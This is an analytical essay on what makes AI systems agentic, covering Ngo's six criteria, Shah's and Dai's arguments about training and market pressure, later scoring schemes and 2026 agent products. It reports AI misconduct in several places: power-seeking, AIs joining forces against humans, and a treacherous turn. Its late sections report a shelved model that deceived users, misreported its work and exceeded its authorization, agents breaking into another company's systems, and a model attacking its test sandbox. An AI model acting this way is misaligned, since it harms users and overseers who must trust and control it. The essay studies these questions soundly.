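Ngo distinguished the ability to plan from actually planning. He expected highly intelligent agents to be capable of long and sophisticated plans, but thought that, like people, they might not always make them. His example was a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then that one". If someone asks it how to reduce traffic in a city, it might estimate the number of cars and then the capacity of the roads. It would not consider persuading the mayor to install more sensors so that it could give a better answer, because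 that plan does not have this form.

Some researchers hoped to create such limits through "myopic" training, which aims to produce agents that consider only the near term. Ngo mentioned this in 2020 as one route to a restricted planner, but he later sounded more doubtful. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he argued that a highly competent system must have faced some pressure to achieve things over long periods. He had seen no explanation of how training could apply that pressure without also making the agent pursue long-term goals.

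### Consequentialism and scale

Ngo used "consequentialism" for agents whose preferences between actions depend mainly on what the actions lead to. This is broader than the usual meaning in philosophy, where consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. For example, a thoroughly consequentialist accountant would forge a receipt whenever the expected results were better, while an accountant with firm rules would refuse even if the forgery would save the company.

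People are Ngo's example of capable agents who are far from fully consequentialist. They obey moral rules about how to act and also rules about how to think, like a juror who refuses to consider evidence the judge has excluded. One commenter thought Ngo had understated this, because people also act from habit or instinct, copy each other, and do things simply because they feel good.

Another reader doubted that following rules counts against consequentialism. If the results of a forgery are hard to predict, an accountant who never forges anything may do better over a career than one who weighs each case, and may have adopted the rule for that reason. This accountant behaves like one who thinks forgery is wrong whatever the results, but the two would act differently if forgery became reliably profitable. This is another case where it helps to know how someone thinks.

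Scale is how distant a plan's effects can be, in space or time, and still influence the agent's choice. An irrigation program that considers only this week's crop may drain a well that the farm will need next summer. One that plans decades ahead may save water, or buy the neighbour's well. Ngo noted that agents which care only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of their actions. He considered scale crucial for AI that acts in the real world, but developers always train AI in small-scale settings, so large-scale goals would have to develop by generalisation.

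Shimi asked what it means for a choice to be "sensitive" to long-term effects, and whether the agent must prefer long-term plans or give the far future the same weight as the near future. Ngo meant only that differences in the expected long-term or large-scale results sometimes change what the agent does now. Shimi pointed out that this is a matter of degree, because a system that puts the long term first once is very different from one that usually does.

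### Coherence and flexibility

Ngo calls a system coherent if all of it works towards the single plan it judges best. This is different from having consistent preferences. Suppose a company's sales department promises delivery within two days while its warehouse slows down to save money. The company lacks coherence even if each department's preferences are consistent.

Individual people lack it too when they have internal conflicts. Ngo's example was a clash between system 1, our fast, intuitive responses, and system 2, our slower, deliberate reasoning, as when someone who has decided to stop smoking lights a cigarette. People whose goals change a lot over time also score lower. He thought our internal conflicts might be accidents of evolution, but he couldn't rule out that a single AI would develop separate parts that conflict in similar ways.

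Flexibility is the ability to adapt a plan as circumstances change instead of repeating the same behaviour. An inflexible agent is sometimes called "sphexish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*. In a well-known account, the wasp leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times.

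Ngo thought an AI might end up inflexible if its first plan was usually good enough in training, or if time spent planning left less time for acting. The same might happen in a large group of AIs that plan together, where each could carry out its part of a plan but would not be very good at rethinking it alone.

### Scores for six kinds of system

Ngo commented on several familiar systems but gave no numerical scores. The table converts his remarks into rough levels. Levels in italics are estimates based on his definitions, for cases he did not discuss specifically.

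| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| GPS navigator | *none* | *low* | low | *low* | *low* | *low* |
| Question-answering system | *low* | low | *low* | *none* | *medium* | *low* |
| Most animals | varies | *low* | varies | *low* | varies | *medium* |
| Human | high | medium | medium | *medium* | medium | *high* |
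| Traditional picture of advanced AI | high | high | high | high | high | high |

The GPS navigator counts as slightly consequentialist because it changes the route when traffic builds up. Ngo thought it might also have slight degrees of some other traits, but he didn't say which. He also thought a question-answering system could lack either planning or consequentialism, and the table shows one with limited planning.

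A mouse scores higher than the question-answering system on several traits, although the system might know more chemistry than any human. Ngo wanted to capture this kind of difference. The older arguments about AI risk started from a system like the one in the bottom row, and he thought that a very intelligent system might instead resemble the one in the third row.

One reader doubted that a superintelligent question-answering system could do without planning, because answering questions about long-term projects requires it to plan on someone else's behalf. If a government asks how to eliminate malaria in 30 years, a good answer is a 30-year plan. The system would need considerable planning ability to produce one, but it could still score low on scale because it may be indifferent to whether anyone carries the plan out.

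### Agency and the pursuit of power

Whether a system seeks power depends on its goals as well as on how highly it scores on the six criteria. Following Paul Christiano, Ngo called an agent "influence-seeking" if it pursues power, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. A highly agentic AI might never seek influence if its goal is to remain subordinate to humans, while an AI that wants power for its own sake might seek it despite lacking many of the six traits. For example, a program might have learned to request more access whenever a form offers it, with no plan for using the access. Ngo separately considered the case where people give power to an AI that never aimed for it.

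A reader weakened the example of the subordinate AI by objecting that such an AI might try to make certain that it remains subordinate. It might, for instance, gather resources to protect its owners from anyone who could take control of it. This resembles Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and never stops checking that it has them.

Whether the objection works depends on how the AI understands its goal. If the goal is to maximise the chance that it will be subordinate for the next thousand years, the AI has a reason to gather resources. If it follows a rule like "take no major step without permission", it has no such reason, because gathering resources without permission would break the rule now. Ngo explicitly allowed goals like this, which concern an agent's own conduct. But an AI that treats subordination as a rule scores lower on consequentialism, at least for this goal.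 So the content of a goal and the degree of agency are less separate than the example suggests.

### Groups that are more or less agentic than their members

Ngo saw no reason why all six traits had to occur in a single neural network. A group of AI systems can also have them, to a different degree than its members do.

A group can be more agentic than its members, as in Shah's chain of one-hour services. One reader of Ngo's argument gave another example, in which a mediocre AI plays the stock market by asking a superintelligent question-answering system which trades will make the most money. The question-answering system may not have the goal of making money, and the trader may be fairly stupid, but together they could be a formidable agent. Ngo saw a possible benefit in specialisation, since developers might be able to use some members of such a group safely without the rest.

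A group can also be less agentic than its members. If ten highly agentic systems compete for the same computing budget, each may hide information from the others and none will work towards a common plan. The group would therefore score low on coherence.

Ngo thought that whether a group of AIs is goal-directed depends largely on how its members were trained. If they learned mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be goal-directed, even when no member is very agentic. Competition during training would undermine the group's unity, but it might also teach each member to seek influence in the short term to beat the others. If the members never interacted in training, their cooperation would depend on how well their existing skills carry over. He added that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to join forces while humans and well-behaved AIs held most of the power. They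 could also make promises in ways that people cannot, for instance by sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect.

Copies of a single system are a simpler case because they should understand each other well and largely share the same goals, so researchers might be able to predict the group's behaviour by studying the original. In his interview with Filan, Ngo expected many copies of a system to be common because copying a trained model costs so little. He did not think having many copies would provide much safety, since they would probably match the original in whether they do what people want. Drexler hoped that AI systems could check each other if they had different training and conflicting roles, which identical copies lack.

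### Overlaps, and the missing rule for combining scores

The six traits are not independent. Coherence means working towards the plan the system judges best, so it requires some ability to make plans and compare them. This is presumably why the calculator scores "none" for coherence, even though its parts don't work against each other. Flexibility also requires planning, since the system must have a plan before it can adapt it. Planning and scale will tend to go together, because there is little point in considering ten-year plans if nothing after the first hour affects the choice.

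Scale also overlaps with the other criteria. A reader asked Ngo why the AI that converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis would need a large-scale goal to be dangerous, since its goal seems narrow. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad term, because what he had in mind depends partly on how the agent thinks about its goal. Another commenter compared an AI that tries to prove the hypothesis by thinking with one that first takes over the galaxy's resources. The commenter suggested that the two might have the same goal but differ in agency, since the second considers larger and more varied plans and must be aware of itself as something that can act on the world. Ngo's six criteria seem to support this reading. If it is right, scale describes how an agent pursues its goal as much as the goal itself.

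Ngo also gave no rule for combining the scores, and different rules can rank the same agents differently. Suppose each trait gets a score from 0 to 3. A household robot scores 3 on everything except scale, where it scores 0 because it ignores everything outside the house. A business manager scores 2 on every trait. Adding the scores makes the robot more agentic, by 15 to 12, but multiplying them makes the manager more agentic, by 64 to 0.

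In reply to Shimi, Ngo said that a system should count as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the criteria. The robot scores highly on five of the six, so it is an agent by this standard. But Ngo had also argued that agents will pursue power only if their goals are large enough in scale for power to help. A count of high scores may therefore be good enough for deciding what to call an agent, but it is a poor guide to which agents will be dangerous, because scale seems to deserve more than equal weight in predicting danger.

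### Shimi's questions

In most of his comments on the criteria, Shimi asked how much of each trait a system needs. On coherence, he agreed that an agent whose goal never changes would be very dangerous, but doubted that goal-directed agents must keep one goal forever. Ngo agreed that they need not, but said the goal has to last for more than a few minutes and the whole system has to work towards it. Even an assistant whose goal changes every hour as its users ask for different things meets this minimum, although it may have no reason to protect its current goal from the next request.

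Shimi also thought that Ngo's restricted planners might still be goal-directed, because limiting the actions a system considers makes a deceptive plan harder to carry out but doesn't stop the system from having a goal. Ngo replied that a low score on one trait contributes to a lack of goal-directedness but doesn't guarantee it. He said, for example, that people who consider only things they have seen others do are less goal-directed than they could be.

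Shimi raised a more basic problem about the objective, arguing that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together implicitly describe an optimiser, because a system that picks the best plan needs some standard for what is best. Ngo, who had criticised Hubinger and colleagues for requiring an "explicitly represented" objective, replied that his own criteria rely on the system representing how valuable its choices are.

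For example, a robot choosing between three doors might contain a general standard, such as "reach the lab quickly", and use it to evaluate each door. Or it might contain only three numbers, say 8, 3 and 5, which training has attached to the doors in this situation. In the second case, the robot represents the value of its choices without any stated objective. This makes Ngo's requirement easier to meet but less informative, because we can't tell from the numbers alone what they measure or what they would be in a different building.

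Shimi replied that the phrase "explicitly represented" at least made it obvious that the idea of such an objective was strange and needed explaining. He thought Ngo's wording kept essentially the same idea but made the problem harder to notice, though it might turn out better in the long run if it helped someone find a clearer definition. His criticism seems right. Consequentialism is the criterion that connects an agent's plans to its goals, and Ngo's definition of it uses "value" without explaining what makes something inside a network a value.

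Ngo also held that an agent's goals are expressed in whatever concepts it has, which may refer to outcomes, rules of conduct or its own thoughts. Shimi asked whether this amounts to a utility function that gives the same value to any situations the agent's concepts don't distinguish. For instance, an agent that thinks only in terms of full and empty cups would value a cup of tea and a cup of coffee equally. Ngo liked the idea of grouping situations this way but worried that talk of utility functions creates a false impression of mathematical clarity. He tentatively expected the goals of advanced AI to resemble high-level human thought. Shimi pointed out that this seemed to conflict with Ngo's criticism of Dennett, that we can't assume a neural network's goals are like ours.

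### Whether the traits can come apart

Six separate scales are most useful if an AI can score high on some and low on others. In an interview with Ngo, Filan compared the traits to sliders and contrasted this with Yudkowsky's view that there is one natural way for a capable system to shape the world towards its goals. If Yudkowsky is right, increasing a system's intelligence far enough will move all the sliders.

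Ngo agreed with more of this than his debate with Yudkowsky might suggest. To carry out a complicated instruction, an obedient AI has to work out intermediate steps and achieve them one by one. Its designers want it to use steel, money and electricity along the way, but not to manipulate people, even though that could also help it carry out the instruction. Ngo said this exception for humans becomes increasingly unnatural as systems become more intelligent.

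He disagreed about when the traits become inseparable. He thought they might be inseparable in an extremely intelligent system but still separable in one that is somewhat better than humans at most jobs. He hoped that AI would surpass people at useful things like mathematics and safety research before it surpassed them at seeking power.

Filan objected that an AI doing good safety research has to reason about how to achieve an end and know a lot about people to tell which research would help them. Those two abilities may be enough for it to treat people as means to an end. Ngo accepted this as a reason not to simply ask an AI to solve the problem and wait for its answer, though he saw no proof that closer supervision would fail. A safe combination of traits may therefore be hard to choose, because a valuable task can require most of them.

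### Later graded schemes

Other researchers have since proposed graded descriptions of agency, usually with more attention to systems that companies were about to release. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
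- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on each other over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

They gave the example of writing a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. It scores higher on underspecification because nobody tells it which papers matter, and higher on directness because nobody approves each step.

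Chan and colleagues distinguished agency from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues did not consider them agentic. They also insisted that calling a system agentic does not relieve its makers of responsibility for the harm it does.

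Of the four properties, only long-term planning closely matches anything on Ngo's list, combining his criteria of planning and scale. Their definition of goal-directedness is about behaviour, and it applies whether a system pursues an objective it was designed for or a goal of its own. Directness of impact has no counterpart in Ngo's scheme. A trading program becomes more agentic by their standard when its owner stops approving each trade, although nothing inside the program has changed. This standard helps in anticipating harm, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traces the new risks of agentic systems to the same four properties. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

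Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, went further and assigned levels from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so limited control over physical objects counts for as much as moderate influence through human intermediaries. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, with the ability to break a goal into subgoals somewhere in the middle. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. They scored four systems as follows:

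| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles are much easier to apply than Ngo's criteria, since they mostly require knowing what a system can do and where people use it, but they measure something different. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo for goal complexity because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, while AlphaGo has the single goal of winning at Go. AlphaGo would probably score higher on Ngo's planning criterion, because it compares long sequences of moves and, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted, ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning needed to break very complex requests into parts.

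Neither scheme has an equivalent of Ngo's self-awareness or coherence. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists a related attribute, "temporal coherence". It credits the term to a 2025 paper by Bent and connects it with an AI's memory. This is close to the issue Shimi raised about how long a goal must last, since a system that does not retain a goal cannot keep pursuing it unless someone gives it the goal again.

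Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stressed that a system's profile can change when its developers add tools, memory or better reasoning, even if the underlying model stays the same. If a chatbot gains control of a web browser, its efficacy rises immediately. Its scores on Ngo's criteria might not change at first, although a system that can see the results of its actions has more opportunity to learn that it is part of the world.

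## Does training or economic pressure turn AI systems into agents?

Developers can make a system more of an agent in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense by giving it tools, but it is less clear what would produce the internal traits on Ngo's list. Intelligence alone might produce them, if any system that understands the world well enough starts to pursue goals in it. Training might produce them, because some methods reward planning and persistence. Or developers might build them in deliberately because customers want agents.

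What developers can do about goal-directed AI depends on what causes it. If intelligence alone produces goals, every very capable AI will have them, and developers can only try to make those goals good. If the training method produces them, developers can look for an equally effective method that doesn't. If developers build goal-directed AI because customers want it, they may already know how to build something else but would lose business by doing so.

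Shah and Ngo both denied that intelligence alone makes a system goal-directed. But both thought that how people would train advanced AI, and what they would want from it, were good reasons to expect it to be goal-directed anyway.

### Ngo's claim that agency needs selection

Ngo argued in September 2020 that these traits develop only if training selects for them. Training selects for an ability when it improves a network's score. Suppose a network learns to forecast tomorrow's temperature from past weather records. Making plans to get more weather stations built wouldn't improve its forecasts, because it can't carry out the plans, so training wouldn't select for planning.

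Ngo thought that a very intelligent system would acquire the traits more easily. But he could imagine that, with more training on text and on examples of good answers, the language models of 2020 could improve enough to answer questions that no human could and still have none of the six traits. He compared them to the human visual system, which is very useful but isn't itself very goal-directed.

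Ngo supported this with Moravec's paradox, which holds that the mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Computers beat the world chess champion long before robots could reliably clear a table. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining sight and movement, which now feel effortless, and very little time on chess. Goals and desires are also deeply ingrained in us, so Ngo suggested that an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one that has goals and desires. Understanding the world and changing it may seem inseparable to us only because evolution selected our ancestors for acting successfully. If so, even reinforcement learning might not produce full agency in a system that mostly learns to answer questions.

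The paradox seems to be fairly weak evidence for this. It is a rule of thumb about what engineers have found difficult, and it doesn't apply equally to everything on Ngo's list. Desires evolved long before long-term planning did. A mouse wants food but presumably doesn't plan far ahead. By the paradox's logic, long-term planning could be one of the easier abilities to build into a machine.

Ngo didn't think researchers could tell from a system's design whether it would become an agent. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, a system learns directly which actions tend to work, while in "model-based" learning it also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, which it can use to plan. Ngo predicted that a human-level AI would plan even if its training was model-free, using a model of the world that nobody had deliberately built in. He thought the kind of training a system received would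 matter more than its design.

### Environments that reward planning

Ngo also gave the case against his own claim. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended environment, and AI may need something similar. Developers might train an agent with reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world, or through very long conversations. Agents that consider the distant effects of their actions will generally do better in these settings, so training will select for agency along with intelligence.

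Suppose a simulated world has a winter in which no food grows. An agent that gathers food only when it is hungry will starve, while one that stores food in autumn will survive, so training favours storing. But the agent may be storing food by instinct rather than planning, as squirrels do when they bury nuts before they have experienced a winter. Instinct works as well as planning if every year is the same, but planning has a clear advantage if the food, the dangers and the length of the winter keep changing.

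Competition makes planning more useful because opponents learn to exploit fixed habits. An agent that trains against other agents has to adapt its plans quickly, and it benefits from considering more possibilities and looking further ahead than its rivals. Ngo expected this kind of training to produce more agentic systems. But he found the overall effect of interactions between many agents very hard to predict, since among humans they also led to altruism, sometimes of a kind that doesn't depend on consequences.

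Ngo's claim that agency arises only when it is selected for is compatible with highly agentic AI. On this view, whether AI becomes highly agentic depends on whether developers can reach human-level intelligence by training systems on text and questions, or have to train them in environments that reward planning. Ngo thought it very uncertain which approach would work best.

### Why buyers might prefer agents

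Ngo then argued that economic pressure would push researchers towards whichever methods produce the most agentic AI. The argument needs three premises:

1. Several training methods can produce highly capable AI.
2. More agentic systems are more useful.
3. Alignment problems, in which AI systems pursue things their developers did not intend, don't become serious until AI is close to human level.

If the first premise is false, only one method of building AI succeeds, so the market can't influence which method researchers choose, and AI will be as agentic as that method makes it. Ngo supported the second premise by pointing out that the broader a task is, the more valuable it is for an AI to find ways of doing it that nobody trained it in. He compared a system that answers questions accurately with one that has the goal of helping its users understand the world. If a student asks for the formula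 for the load on a beam, the first system gives her the right formula, while the second may notice that she has confused mass with weight and ask what she is trying to build.

The third premise matters because an agent that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is less useful to them. If such problems had appeared early and been expensive, buyers might have preferred tools that only answer questions. Ngo noted that most safety researchers would probably want developers to build less agentic systems first, then use them to help make more agentic ones safe. Economic pressure would push developers to build the more agentic systems sooner.

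He added that an AI able to modify itself would have its own reason to become more agentic, because this would help it achieve its goals. Like the force Grace described, this incentive can strengthen an agent's goals but can't explain how a system without goals would come to have them.

### Shah's reasons from January 2019

Shah had examined the economic argument a year and a half earlier. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural that they would build AI that has goals too. Shah pointed out that this only shows that the person and the AI *together* should work towards a goal. But if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it is probably best to let it make most or all of the decisions. For example, an investor whose AI picks shares far better than she does will lose money, on average, every time she overrules it.

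Another reason is that a system pursuing a goal can find solutions that people wouldn't have thought of. Shah's example was move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled professional players. A system that only imitated professionals would have been very unlikely to play it. Shah considered goal-directed behaviour one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance, though he thought it worth looking for others. For instance, a system might learn how people reason and then reason that way for much longer than any person could.

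A reader asked whether AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without studying human games, was goal-directed. Shah said it was, as long as it searched through possible moves. Its neural network alone would not be, although it would still beat the person who asked. This weakens the argument from move 37 a little, because search can discover brilliant moves during training that the network then learns to play without searching. People might therefore get superhuman skill from a system that isn't goal-directed, at least in situations similar to those it trained on.

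Shah gave less weight to the fact that the intelligent agents we know of, humans and perhaps some animals, are goal-directed. Humans are only one example, and octopuses, which might be another, are also products of evolution. He thought this was a reason to be wary of creating AI by a blind evolutionary search, but only weak evidence that every good AI would have goals.

Shah was puzzled by the argument that developers should build goal-directed AI because it is easier to predict. We can predict that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat Shah without knowing which moves Carlsen would make. But if goal-directed AI tends to cause catastrophes, being able to predict them is little reason to build it.

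### The trouble with training a CEO

Shah's best guess was that reinforcement learning would take AI beyond human performance. In theory, it produces an agent that maximises its total reward over the rest of time, which sounds like the long-term goal-directed agent that people worried about. But he thought the systems of 2019 mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before. He didn't expect them to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against people, because that would be unlike anything they had done in training.

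Their training also took place in episodes, such as a single game, and the reward depended only on what happened within the episode. An agent that spent a whole episode making money for later would earn no reward, so training would select against it. Shah therefore expected agents to pursue goals until the end of an episode but not beyond it.

Training a system for some jobs, like running a company, would require very long episodes. Most simply, developers could write a reward function for good management, then let the system try many ways of being a CEO and learn from the results. If each attempt lasts five years and the system needs 10,000 attempts, training would require 50,000 years of running companies in total.

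A system could avoid this if it learned to predict the effects of its actions from shorter stretches of experience and then used those predictions to plan further ahead. Shah didn't expect this to work. He told a reader that, with enough data and computing power, agents that planned with a learned model did worse in practice than agents that learned directly what to do. He speculated that such a model is accurate only about familiar actions, so a search for the best action finds either a familiar one or a nonsensical one that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well. He concluded that an AI CEO would probably require something other than standard reinforcement learning, and that the resulting system might not be goal-directed.

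In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah said that a network trained by reinforcement follows rules of thumb that have tended to go with high reward, rather than working out what will get the most reward. Yet he thought that if human-level AI arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques, there was roughly a 70% chance that it would be a learned optimiser. The usual training procedure is simple and inefficient, so he expected any sophisticated learning to take place inside the trained network. He imagined a jumble of rules of thumb that together tend towards some outcome but don't separate neatly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it. Such a system would count as an agent in several of Ngo's senses, but it is far from an AI with a single goal written into it.

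### Competition between builders

In a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Wei Dai argued that any alternative to goal-directed agents has to be both safe and efficient, and that competitive pressure may turn it into something close to a goal-directed agent anyway.

Suppose two companies sell AI systems that prepare tax returns for businesses. One system stops for a person's approval at each of 30 steps, while the other shows a person only the finished return. If each approval takes ten minutes, the first system needs five extra hours for every return. To compete, its maker might drop approval for the small steps, then for most steps, until its product is much like its rival's, even if nobody at either company wants an agent for its own sake.

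Another of Shah's readers gave examples from war and finance. Remotely piloted drones need a constant radio link, which enemies can jam, and air combat already strains human reaction times. The US military was therefore moving from requiring a human order before a robot attacks to having people supervise and intervene if something goes wrong, though with some missile defences they have only seconds to do so. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault, yet companies kept giving trading programs control of enormous sums. These cases show that competition can reduce human control. They are weaker evidence that it produces agents, since a missile defence system can act without human approval and still score low on most of Ngo's criteria.

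Dai also suggested that goal-directed AI could help people cooperate. A group whose members don't trust each other could jointly build an agent and check that its goal combines their interests fairly. Groups that couldn't do this might fall behind and have to copy those that could. This argument is more speculative because it depends on people being able to read an AI's goal.

Shah accepted that companies might build dangerous agents because they underestimated the danger or were racing each other. He hoped researchers could convince everyone who mattered that the danger was significant, which would make safer designs more attractive. Still, he said Dai's point about efficiency had changed his mind significantly.

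### What changes if the cause is economic

Shah thought it mattered in practice whether AI would pursue goals because of a theorem or because of incentives. Nobody can change a theorem, but if AI pursues goals because people build it that way, they can build systems that do the same work without pursuing goals. Governments can also change what is profitable, for instance by making companies pay for the damage their agents do.

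One reader thought this made less difference than it seemed to, because even if researchers worked out how to build useful AI without goals, other people would still have an incentive to build AI with them. The reader had always considered this the more pressing problem. Another participant took seriously the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, but still thought people's incentives to build agents were the larger source of risk. Some people may also want to build agents for reasons other than money. A few commenters said that they or people they knew were motivated by the wish to create an artificial mind, much as others wish to have a child.

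So the choice of whether to build agents belongs more to builders collectively than to any one of them, because a company that sells only question-answering systems leaves the market for agents to its competitors. One of Shah's readers also doubted that avoiding agents was clearly a good idea. If dangerous AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, it may be better for the first visibly dangerous system to be a fairly weak agent, which would serve as a warning, than a very powerful question-answering system.

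### The market for agents, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a shift from asking AI anything to asking it to do anything, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025* (2025). The company's later products fit this description. In July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out across the user's files and apps. It can work on a project for hours and continue on a schedule while the user is away. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, the coding agent on which ChatGPT Work is based, and over 1 million of them used it for work other than software development.

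Later that month, OpenAI (2026) told business customers that the challenge was now to make agents reliable, no longer to prove that they could work. The manager of OpenAI's main products wanted to build a personal agent that could help with everything in a person's life, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In the programme for its developer conference, OpenAI offered to show developers how to stop delegating individual tasks and let Codex tackle "entire problems and goals".

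These are a company's own product descriptions, but they are good evidence of what it thinks customers will pay for. Ngo's second premise has held up well. So has his expectation that breadth would make agency valuable, since the selling point of ChatGPT Work is that it can decide how to do a job that nobody has broken into steps.

The record also partly supports Dai. Users of ChatGPT Work can ask to approve important actions, and companies can restrict what it does. But the product has an "auto-review" feature, in which another AI model checks important actions before they happen. A model can do this much faster than a person, so auto-review reduces both the time spent on checking and the human involvement.

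Shah's doubts about reinforcement learning have held up less well. He was right that agents would need something beyond the standard method of 2019. Companies now usually start with a language model that has learned a great deal from human writing, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to teach it from scratch what a budget or a sales meeting is. But the resulting systems can carry out assigned projects in offices they have never encountered, and the easiest way to predict what they will do next is often to ask what would complete the project. By Shah's test, this makes them goal-directed to a considerable degree. His point about CEOs still stands, because a few hours is a tiny part of a five-year job.

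### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Customer demand is not the only thing that determines whether a company releases an agent. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and had designed to do more complex tasks without human help. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. Tests also found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

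After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described that run as the largest the company had planned.

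This restraint supports Shah's prediction in his 2019 interview that developers would respond to safety problems by correcting them, instead of patching over the symptoms and releasing the system again. But the delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and, according to its list of announcements, introduced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved version 6.1. The company postponed particular agents until they behaved better in its tests, but it did not switch to less agentic products. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, such as giving new models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

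The companies also preferred to slow down together. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development in June. In September the heads of both companies joined others in the industry in calling for slower development, and OpenAI's *AI policy window* supported international arrangements for deciding when development should slow or stop. This is what one would expect if Dai was right about competition, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, while a pause that covers everyone leaves its market position much the same.

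OpenAI's rules allow for the same pressure. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with highly dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But another clause, which AINews quoted, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's decision to take more risk could loosen the rules at another.

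Ngo's third premise, that alignment problems stay mild until AI is close to human level, is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about how close the systems of 2026 are. Serious problems appeared only after companies had built major products around agents and millions of people had begun to use them. By then the problems could delay a release without reversing the trend toward agents. The argument that economic pressure will produce agents may therefore depend less on the third premise than Ngo thought, at least while each incident does limited harm.

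### Separating the effect of training from the effect of demand

The rise of commercial agents fits Ngo's economic argument, but it also fits the view that reinforcement learning turns capable models into agents whether or not anyone wants them. Companies that want to sell agents train their models to act, so demand and training have changed together. Demand affects the models through training, somewhat as hunters' demand for dogs that fetch shaped retrievers through breeding, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two made the models agentic.

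The two explanations make different predictions about cases that the market rarely produces. Suppose a company wants a system that only answers mathematical questions, and trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. If this kind of training is enough to create agents, the system should make long-term plans when given tools and an open-ended task, even though no customer asked for that. If agency requires the kind of selection Ngo described, the system should be much worse at this than an equally knowledgeable model trained on long projects. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same language model, one in each way, and giving both the same unfamiliar task. They could repeat the test with larger models to see how much intelligence contributes.

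Traits that nobody wants make it easier to separate the effects of training from those of economic pressure. Customers will pay for an agent that works for hours, so its developer may have made it persistent on purpose. They don't want one that misreports its work, and OpenAI refused to sell them one, so the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra more likely came from something unintended in its training. Demand may still have played a part. If customers want difficult jobs finished and training rewards a model for finishing them, the model may learn both to give up less often and to ignore limits that get in the way. Jain's description of a model that was less lazy and also worse at staying within its authority fits this explanation, though one model can't establish the connection.

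OpenAI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that overstepping doesn't inevitably increase with intelligence. The company gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. The result may overstate how well Astra behaves elsewhere, because a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it. OpenAI attributed the improvement to changes in training, including more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning.

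## Do goals learned on small tasks extend to large ones?

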